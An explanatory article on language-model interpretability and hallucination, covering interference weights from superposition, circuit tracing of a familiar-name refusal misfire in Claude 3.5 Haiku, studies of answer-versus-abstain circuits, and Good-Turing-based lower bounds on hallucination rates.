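A language model has to connect its features to one another and to its output, and these connections share space, as the features do. Training that strengthens two useful connections can therefore also strengthen a useless or harmful one. Anthropic researchers described a related kind of error in 2021, the year before they published their toy models of superposition.

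### "Keep in bay"

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with a single layer of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. One set of weights in each head determines how strongly it reads from each earlier token, and another determines how the copied information changes the score of each possible next token. Together they produce what the researchers call skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" comes somewhere earlier in the text, "in" is the current token and "mind" is the next.

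If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The amount it adds to a score is roughly a product of two factors:

$$\text{boost}(\text{keep},\text{in},\text{mind}) = f_1(\text{keep},\text{in}) \times f_2(\text{keep},\text{mind}).$$

Here $f_1$ is how strongly the head reads "keep" when the current token is "in", and $f_2$ is how much copying "keep" raises the score of "mind". Neither factor depends on all three tokens. Suppose the head adds 2 to the score of each correct phrase. The boosts for the two wrong phrases must then multiply to 4, because they consist of the same four factors as the boosts for the correct phrases. They can be 2 and 2, or 4 and 1, but neither can be zero.

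The model could avoid this error by using a separate head for each phrase, but it has few heads and must handle a great many phrases. It could also lower the score of "bay" whenever the current token is "in", but that would also affect texts without "keep". Elhage and colleagues think sharing the head is probably beneficial on balance. They often saw such errors, though they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting. They left open how much the errors increase the loss and whether larger models make them too.

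### Virtual weights and interference weights

All parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every part reads from and adds to. Multiplying one part's output matrix by a later part's input matrix gives the direct effect of each unit in the first part on each unit in the second. These effects are called virtual weights. The residual stream usually has far fewer dimensions than there are units to connect, so the virtual weights can't all vary independently.

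*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows the consequence of this in a version of the small network that compresses a list of features and restores it. The network had 20 dimensions for 100 features, each active on 2 percent of inputs. Ideally, each output would depend only on its own feature, which requires 100 virtual weights of 1 and 9,900 of zero. But all 10,000 are computed from 2,000 trained numbers. If the 100 useful weights are all 1, the other 9,900 must have a typical (root-mean-square) size of at least 0.2, by the same calculation that gives the Welch bound.

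To find out which weights were useful, the researchers set each one to zero and measured the loss. If the loss rose, the weight was helping. If it fell or stayed the same, the weight was an interference weight, a useless or harmful weight that exists only because the network is compressed. Olah and colleagues also consider defining interference as the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal one, which lets a single weight be partly useful and partly interference. The language-model study described below uses the first definition and tests weights by setting them to zero.

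When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. One would expect this if the task determines the useful weights and chance effects of compression determine the interference weights.

In this network, the interference weights could almost be identified by their size. The researchers then trained a network on a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that combined several features. In that network, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the overlap in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their one change to the set-up was to keep the compressing matrix fixed during training. They also learned a ranking of the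 weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones together, which brought the loss below that of the full network. The interference weights were therefore harmful as a group, which removing them one at a time can't show.

### A language model as 331 million connections

The Anthropic study in Transformer Circuits Thread applied the removal test to a transformer trained on ordinary English text and computer code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and one layer, which contains four attention heads and a block of 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it can read 1,024 tokens at a time.

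Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the work of the neuron block with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. A correction term makes up for what the transcoder gets wrong. They then multiplied out every connection:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions, directly | Output scores | 21.0 million |
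| Tokens and positions, directly | Features | 21.0 million |
| Features | Output scores | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions, through four heads | Output scores | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions, through four heads | Features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Strength of attention in four heads | 104.9 million |

The model has about 2.9 million parameters, so this comes to more than 100 virtual weights per parameter. The expansion shows each connection as a number but adds no abilities, since with the correction term it computes exactly what the original model does.

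### From "IN" to "utions"

The researchers' main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, written in capital letters in the title of an academic paper. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Its output score for each token is the sum of contributions from three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the neuron path to "ATION". "E" still has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

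In the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", the end of words like "solutions". The token "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training set.

Two measurements show how much this matters. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change if the weight were zero. *Helpfulness* is the amount by which the average loss would rise, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. Suppose a weight $w$ adds to the score of one output token whenever the current token is "IN", the model gives that output a probability $p$ each time, and it actually follows a fraction $q$ of the time. Per occurrence of "IN", the researchers' formulas then become

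$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{helpfulness} = \ln\!\big(1-p(1-e^{-w})\big) + wq.$$

If the output never follows, $q$ is zero, and any positive weight has negative helpfulness. The table shows this with invented numbers, chosen to make the gap in effectiveness close to the real model's.

| | "E" after "IN" | "utions" after "IN" |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 2 | 3 |
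| Probability the model gives it | 10% | 0.005% |
| How often it follows | 10% | never |
| Effectiveness (nats) | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| Helpfulness (nats) | 0.11 | −0.00005 |

The weight to "utions" is larger but has about 800 times less effect, because the model already gives "utions" a very low probability. In the real model, it was around 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to cancel the large direct weight. Letter case alone doesn't explain this, since the attention path raised the score of "ely", which is also lowercase.

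This protection depends on the context. In the invented example, if an unusual context weakened the opposing contributions by 7 points, the probability of "utions" would rise about a thousandfold, to 5 percent. A rare coincidence could in principle do that, but the researchers measured only average effects on text like the training data and reported no such case.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case endings. Large weights can also be helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are to the beginnings of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script, and these are useless or harmful. Sorting its weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but still leaves some of the most harmful weights among the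 helpful ones.

Large connections can also cancel each other. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. The input from positions through attention cancels these almost exactly, leaving a small, nearly constant total. Anyone who looked only at the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on a token's position.

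### What the model can do without

The researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights over a billion tokens of text, using a sample chosen to include many of the most and least effective weights. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective were all helpful, and in each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training has evidently corrected the harmful connections that would matter most.

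The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and tested it on new text. The original loss was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Typical fall in the right token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 0.070 | 6.8% |

The loss is much worse when 99 percent of the weights are removed, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones raised the loss more at every level of removal.

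The pruned model could have lost many rare but correct connections along with the useless ones, so these results don't mean that 70 percent of the weights are interference. Effectiveness is an average, so a weight that matters only in a rare context has a low score and is among the first pruned. Suppose a weight reduces the loss by 1 nat on one token in a billion. Its average contribution is then 0.000000001 nats per token, about a fifteenth of what each weight would contribute if all 331 million shared equally in the model's improvement over random guessing. A billion-token test would contain only about one example of its use.

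A separate random sample of 7,765 weights gives a better idea of how much harm remains. About 48 percent of them lowered the loss on average, 13 percent had no effect, and the rest raised it, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful weights in the sample lowered the loss by 0.000144 nats in total, and the harmful ones raised it by 0.0000112. If the sample represents the whole model, the harmful weights raise the loss by roughly 0.5 nats, compared with a reduction of about 6 nats from the helpful ones. This is a crude estimate, because measurement noise inflates both sums and the effects of removing single weights don't add up when many are removed.

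The removal test can also miss the skip-trigram errors from 2021. The weights behind "keep … in bay" may both help on average, because they also produce "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so removing either one could do more harm than good. A network can thus make errors on rare combinations even if no single connection is harmful overall.

### Why training leaves it in place

Training cannot directly adjust the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions", even though the weight only does harm. It is the product of two lists of 256 numbers, the embedding of "IN" and the output weights of "utions". Changing the embedding also changes how "IN" affects every other output, the attention heads and the neurons, while changing the output weights changes the score of "utions" in every context. The table of direct connections between tokens and outputs has 4,096 by 4,096 entries but is built from only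 256 dimensions. Setting one entry to zero without changing any others would generally require 257.

The invented numbers allow a rough estimate of how much removing the connection could raise the loss elsewhere. Suppose training reduces the weight to "utions" from 3 to 0 by moving the embedding of "IN" directly away from the output direction of "utions". Two unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/16, so the scores of the other outputs would shift by about 0.19, some up and some down. If the model's probabilities for those outputs were accurate before, the shifts would raise the loss by up to about 0.018 nats per occurrence of "IN", several hundred times the 0.00005 nats saved by removing the connection. Training can find a less harmful change that avoids the likely outputs, but that change will usually disturb unlikely outputs or other parts of the model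 instead.

Training also puts very little pressure on the model to change. Each occurrence of "IN" pushes the score of "utions" down by only 0.00005, which is the probability the model gives "utions". If "IN" made up one in 10,000 of the 98 million training tokens, it would occur about 9,800 times. At this probability, those occurrences together would push the score down by about 0.5. A single badly predicted token can push the score of the right answer up by more than that.

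Weak gradients help explain why the weight survives, but not why it became large. If each pair of tokens had its own adjustable number, starting at zero, the entry for "IN" and "utions" could never become positive, because "utions" never follows "IN" and every gradient would push the entry down. The large positive weight must therefore come from the numbers it shares with other connections, or from their random starting values.

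The researchers measured the size of the weight, its small effect and its harm, and they checked that the sequence never occurs in the training set. The explanation that compression caused the harmful weight is well supported, but it is an inference, because they didn't train an uncompressed version on the same text for comparison. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped after one pass through the data. More training might have shrunk this particular weight, although the limit of 256 dimensions would have remained.

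### From one layer to many

Large models have the same bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But typical overlaps are smaller in a large model, and its later layers can correct what earlier ones wrote. In 2021, the researchers saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by writing the negative of what they read, which clears space in the stream.

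Nobody can yet check this for every connection in a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, and measuring how much each connection helps would mean running the model over a large body of text with that connection removed. Most large models also rescale the residual stream at each layer by an amount that depends on the input, so their virtual weights are less exact than those of the small model, which has no such step. The unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku look like interference weights, but Transformer Circuits Thread measured the effect of such weights on the loss only in the one-layer model.

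A different description of a model might separate useful connections from interference more cleanly. Some methods split the trained parameters themselves into components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Shi and colleagues note that these methods have so far been scaled to models with about 100 million parameters, and that nobody has tested whether they separate useful connections from interference in a model where the interference is known.

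Developers can also restrict the connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places in the residual stream. These models use simpler mechanisms for individual tasks, but forcing more weights to zero without increasing the model's size makes it less capable. This loss would be expected if dense connections, including some that cause interference, let a model fit more into the same space. Larger sparse models are more capable and use simpler mechanisms than smaller ones.

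In large models, researchers more often start from a visible mistake, such as an invented answer about a familiar name, and trace it back to the features that produced it.

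## Familiar names that make a model answer when it does not know

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced one such mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their own team, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Their explanation is that the model declines to answer by default, and that a familiar name can switch this default off even when the model doesn't know the answer.

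### A refusal that is on by default

The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the neurons in every layer. They traced the model's answers back to the features that contributed to them, then raised or suppressed those features in the original model to see whether the answers changed.

The researchers began with Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a model trained to continue text, since a sport usually follows those words. When the researchers asked the same thing as a chat question, the model's response was an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him.

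In the chat version, sports features still raised the scores of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features raised the score of an apology even more. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activated this group, so it was on by default. "Unknown name" features, which respond to the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and to first names in general, strengthened it further.

The model has features specific to the basketball player Michael Jordan. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". The table shows the results of the researchers' interventions.

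| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" features | Doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Raise "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known" features | Eventually refuses |

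The last row is the main evidence for the misfire. Several of the features that had responded to Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and suppressing them brought the refusal back. The third row fits this explanation less well, because raising the "unknown name" features should have helped produce a refusal. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases come from that quarter.

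Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the misfire as a case where Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example is less extreme, since the model guessed a paper from his field. The guess was also close to a right answer, because Karpathy co-authored "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge". His papers are almost certainly in the training data, unlike a birthday that no document contains, so the model failed to recall a fact or to notice that recall had failed.

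The "don't know" signal also depends on things other than knowledge. In an informal follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes telling the same model to act as a preschool student and asking it for the square root of 27. The model replied "I don't know!", although it gave the correct answer without that instruction. Features for speaking as a child had activated the "don't know" features. In the same role, the model did answer when asked for the square root of 25, and a feature related to difficult problems stayed inactive.

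### Earlier evidence from sparse autoencoders

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names in the open models Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features active on one group but not the other.

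The features that best separated the groups were in the models' middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

The researchers asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names while adding one feature's direction to its internal activity. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100 percent for every kind of name, while adding the "known" feature's direction lowered it only slightly. When they removed the model's ability to write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. As in the Claude experiments, the interventions were strong, with the added direction about twice as large as the activity it changed.

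These features also influenced how the model retrieved facts. Some attention heads copy facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. Raising the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even if it was one the model knew. The feature can therefore make an answer less likely both by promoting a refusal and by weakening retrieval.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base models, before post-training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat models. Post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behavior. But the researchers' labels don't separate out cases where the name is familiar and the fact is unknown. They labeled a name "known" if the model could recall some facts about it, and they left out names for which it got exactly one fact right. Those names may include many of the most relevant cases.

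### Answer first, correct later

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Half of their questions were answerable. The rest were about things nobody knows, such as future events, or came with passages that lacked the information needed to answer them.

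They measured a margin between the two options at the first token of the response:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x).$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$. The set $A$ contains 17 tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and $C$ contains all other tokens. If the highest score is 12 in $C$ and 10 in $A$, the margin is 2, and the answer's first token is about 7.4 times as likely as the refusal's. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6 percent of cases.

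The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones to some extent. But it was still positive for an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41 percent in the smaller Gemma model.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers scaled the output of attention heads and neuron blocks by adjustable amounts. They looked for settings that raised the margin on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones, then kept the parts whose settings resisted pressure in the opposite direction. These parts made up between 2 and 12 percent of each model. The push toward answering built up over roughly the first 80 percent of the layers. The push toward abstention came mostly after that and was often too weak to reverse the decision. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast,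 refusal is the default and recognition has to suppress it. That default may therefore result from how Anthropic trained Claude and not be shared by all chat models.

Amplifying the parts that promote abstention reduced wrong commitments, meaning answers to unanswerable questions:

| Amplification | Average of ten models | Qwen 3.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 38.0% | 43.3% | 27.9% |
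| 3 times | 19.7% | 14.7% | 40.9% | 25.6% |
| 1,000 times | 26.3% | 37.9% | 30.7% | 10.8% |

Tripling the output of these parts had little effect in the two Gemma models. Extreme amplification had a much larger effect in those two, but it undid nearly all of the improvement in most other models. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the models rescale their internal activity, so a huge signal from one part drowns out what earlier layers contributed. They conclude that these parts can correct a decision but can't guarantee on their own that a model will abstain.

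At moderate strength, steering also raised wrong refusals of answerable questions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Half of the questions were answerable, so this increase nearly cancelled the improvement, and the overall error rate fell only from 30.8 to 30.6 percent. Steering made the models refuse more often without making them much better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they could not.

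The labels for the two kinds of parts can also be misleading. A part counts as promoting commitment if it raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so a part that does nothing on answerable questions and pushes toward abstention on unanswerable ones would also count. This may be why removing the "commitment" parts turned 31.7 percent of all test cases from refusals into answers, and only 3.4 percent from answers into refusals.

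A small classifier that read the contributions of these parts separately did better than steering. It raised the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 percentage points and cut wrong refusals from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The models therefore contain information about whether a question can be answered that their decisions don't fully reflect. However, the study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't cover a case like Karpathy's papers.

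### Is a familiar name with an unknown fact a rare coincidence?

This error plausibly occurs because training data rarely combines a familiar name with a question left unanswered. Text that raises a question about a well-known person usually goes on to answer it. In post-training, developers can teach refusals with questions about obscure or invented names, which would leave the combination rare there too.

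Suppose post-training includes 100,000 questions about names. In 90,000 the name is familiar and the model knows the answer, in 9,500 the name is unfamiliar and the model should decline, and in 500 the name is familiar but the model does not know the answer and should also decline. A model that answers whenever it recognizes the name is right on 99.5 percent of these questions and wrongly answers 5 percent of those it should decline. But if users ask about familiar names in half of the questions it should decline, it wrongly answers 50 percent of the questions it should decline.

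These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts how often the two names in a fact, such as a company and its founder, appear in the same training sentence. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counts how often individual names appear in OLMo's training data. Neither counts how often familiar names are paired with facts the model doesn't know. That can't be counted from the text alone, because whether a fact is unknown depends on the model and can even depend on how the question is worded. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* gives the example of models that recognize Raul Maradona as Diego Maradona's sibling but struggle with the same fact when the question starts from Raul.

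The closest available figures describe errors on test questions. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Mistral models 12,293 factual questions. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers typically did, they called it an associated hallucination, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together.

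| Response by Llama 3 | Least popular names | Most popular names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, strongly dependent on the name | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, not strongly dependent on the name | 94% | 34% |

Popular names thus led to far fewer errors overall, but 29 percent of those errors depended strongly on the name, compared with about 1 percent of errors for the least popular names. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, such errors won't be rare in use, however rare they were in training.

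Cheang and colleagues also trained a model to refuse questions that had produced associated hallucinations while keeping its correct answers. The model learned to refuse only 33 percent of these questions, compared with 82 percent when they trained it on the other kind of error. Its internal activity during associated hallucinations looked much like its activity during correct recall, which left little difference for training to use. If such examples had merely been too rare, adding them should have largely solved the problem. More examples would probably help somewhat, but this result suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation.

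### A crude cue, or training that favors answers

A model may be better at recognizing a familiar name than at detecting whether it knows the relevant facts. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In every model, a simple classifier could separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, using only the model's activity before it began to answer. Yet from the smallest model to the largest, the models gave fully correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes under a strict standard. A more lenient standard raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

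Separating correct from false answers about these athletes was much harder, and the results varied between models. In one of Ferrando and colleagues' chat models, the best feature ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If a model has an accurate familiarity signal and a weak correctness signal, post-training will probably teach it to rely on familiarity. That reliance would then persist because the inputs on which it fails are rare, so few training examples would penalize it. The connection from Karpathy's name to the "known answer" features may therefore not be an interference weight, since it probably helps with most questions about him.

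Models can also treat an unfamiliar name as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14 to 20 percent of the made-up names they were given. Rare pairings of real names with missing facts can't explain these errors.

Fame alone doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. In questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer hallucinations when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the rate fell from 34 to 17 percent. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award. This is compatible with the default-refusal account, because the experiment tests which name a model chooses, not whether it answers. A familiar name could suppress the refusal, and a specific association, such as the one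 between Karpathy and ImageNet, could then supply the wrong answer.

Post-training that favors answering would produce the same errors even if a model never mistook a familiar name for one it knew about. The clearest case is Brzezinka's models, which refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, although their internal activity distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly. That signal was too weakly connected to refusal to stop them from answering. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" may encourage developers to leave the connection weak. Some post-training may also add false knowledge. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorize facts they invented during reinforcement learning.

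The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested wrongly refused slightly more often than they wrongly answered, which makes a general bias toward answering a less convincing explanation for their errors. Making such models more cautious mostly replaces wrong answers with wrong refusals. To reduce both, training would have to base the decision to answer on a better signal of whether the model knows the particular fact. Cheang and colleagues found little sign that such a signal exists for associated hallucinations.

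## The birthday bound: facts seen once and the minimum error rate

A model that recognizes a name still can't work out a birthday that its training text never gives. Kalai and colleagues compare this to labeling photos of pets. An algorithm can learn from millions of examples to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was.

For some models, facts missing from the training data lead to a minimum error rate. Researchers can estimate this rate from the facts that appear exactly once in that data, so people often misunderstand where the errors occur.

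### Estimating what the data left out

Suppose someone draws ten documents at random from a large collection, and each document gives one person's birthday. Three are about Ada, two about Ben, two about Cleo, and one each about Dora, Emil and Finn. The missing mass is the probability that the next document will be about somebody else. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of draws about people who appear exactly once. Here those people are Dora, Emil and Finn, so the estimate is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent.

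To see why this works, pick one of the ten documents at random and pretend that it came last. It would have introduced a new person only if it was the one about Dora, Emil or Finn, and the chance of that is 3 in 10. More generally, if person $i$ has probability $p_i$ in each of $n$ independent draws, then

$$E[\text{share of singletons}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}.$$

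The first sum is larger than the second by at most $1/n$.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park during the Second World War while working on German ciphers. It can be used without knowing how many people the collection covers or how often each appears. Ten draws are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million draws, the estimate has a 99 percent probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof.

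The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws, not by the number of people. In the example, three of the six people are singletons and there are ten draws, so the singleton rate is 3/10, or 0.3, not 0.5.

A case with a known answer provides a check. If a collection covers a million people equally often and someone draws a million documents from it at random, about 368,000 people will appear once and another 368,000 will not appear at all. The singleton rate is therefore about 0.368, which matches the probability that the next document is about someone new, although the two numbers are calculated from different groups of people.

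Singletons can be common even in a training set that covers much of the web. Developers try to remove duplicate documents, and in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears just once however large the dataset becomes, as Kalai and Vempala point out in the paper that connected the estimate to hallucinations. Obituaries and the minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

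### Why a calibrated model must guess

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) starts from the difference between predicting text and generating it. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should give both "sandwich" and "salad" a reasonable probability after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences with such probabilities will describe many meals that never happened.

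Calibration links facts seen once to the minimum error rate. A model is calibrated if the things it gives a certain probability happen about that often. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. This doesn't take much skill, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to whole facts rather than single words, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

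In the example with ten documents, about 30 percent of future documents will be about people who aren't in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30 percent of its probability to birthdays that aren't in that data. Nothing in the data distinguishes a new person's true birthday from the 364 false dates, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays from its training data, but it would then predict the next document less accurately.

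With $n$ training documents, each stating at most one fact and all of them true, Kalai and Vempala proved that with a probability of at least 99 percent

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

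This version works for lunches, where the false combinations of person, day, food and place vastly outnumber the true ones, but not for birthdays. Each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels any singleton rate below that.

Calibration matters in this argument only because it makes the model produce statements that aren't in its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, call the probability of such statements the innovation rate. If all the training data is true, a model can't hallucinate without innovating. They proved that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, with high probability, a model also can't innovate without hallucinating, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements about arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava also ruled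 out a possibility that one of the earlier bounds had left open, that a larger training set could by itself remove the errors of a model that still innovates.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Kalai and Vempala's model included neither questions nor a way to say "I don't know". They added both, with Nachum and Zhang, in the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which led to the 2026 article in *Nature*. A proof that models must err has to account for models that never do. Kalai and colleagues note that a model makes no errors if it always says "I don't know" or if it recites a random document from error-free training data. The proof depends on the fact that both such models represent the training text poorly.

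They compared generating an answer with a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Half of the examples in this "is it valid?" problem come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. For example, "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible errors, the classifier accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

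$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses the classifier accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

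The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make, one of which is accepting an error. Half of the examples are errors, all equally likely, so each one appears with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. But the classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

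The classifier can also reject valid responses. Suppose the valid responses it rejects make up 40 percent of the training distribution. They are then 20 percent of the examples, because only half of the examples come from that distribution. A calibrated model must generate rejected responses 40 percent of the time. Few of these can be valid, because the model assigns each rejected response a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid responses can contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ in total. The remainder, nearly 40 percent, must be errors, again about twice the classification error.

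For questions, the ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the ratio is 0.0055. The table applies the formula to three models that know nothing about the people they are asked about. It assumes that every answer in the training distribution is the right date. In all three cases the classifier is right only half the time on average, so twice its error rate is 1.

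| The model's response | $\delta$ | Minimum error rate from the formula | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| January 1 for everyone | 0.997 | none | 0.997 |
| "I don't know" for everyone | 1 | none | 0 |

The first model is calibrated, and the formula is almost exact for it. The other two are badly miscalibrated, so the formula gives no minimum error rate for either, although one is nearly always wrong and the other is never wrong.

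Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose a model gives the accepted responses a total probability of 60 percent, but they make up only 50 percent of the text. Multiplying the probabilities of these responses by a factor slightly below 1 and raising the others to compensate would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this factor has magnitude exactly $\delta$. So if training reaches a point where no such adjustment lowers the loss, $\delta$ is zero.

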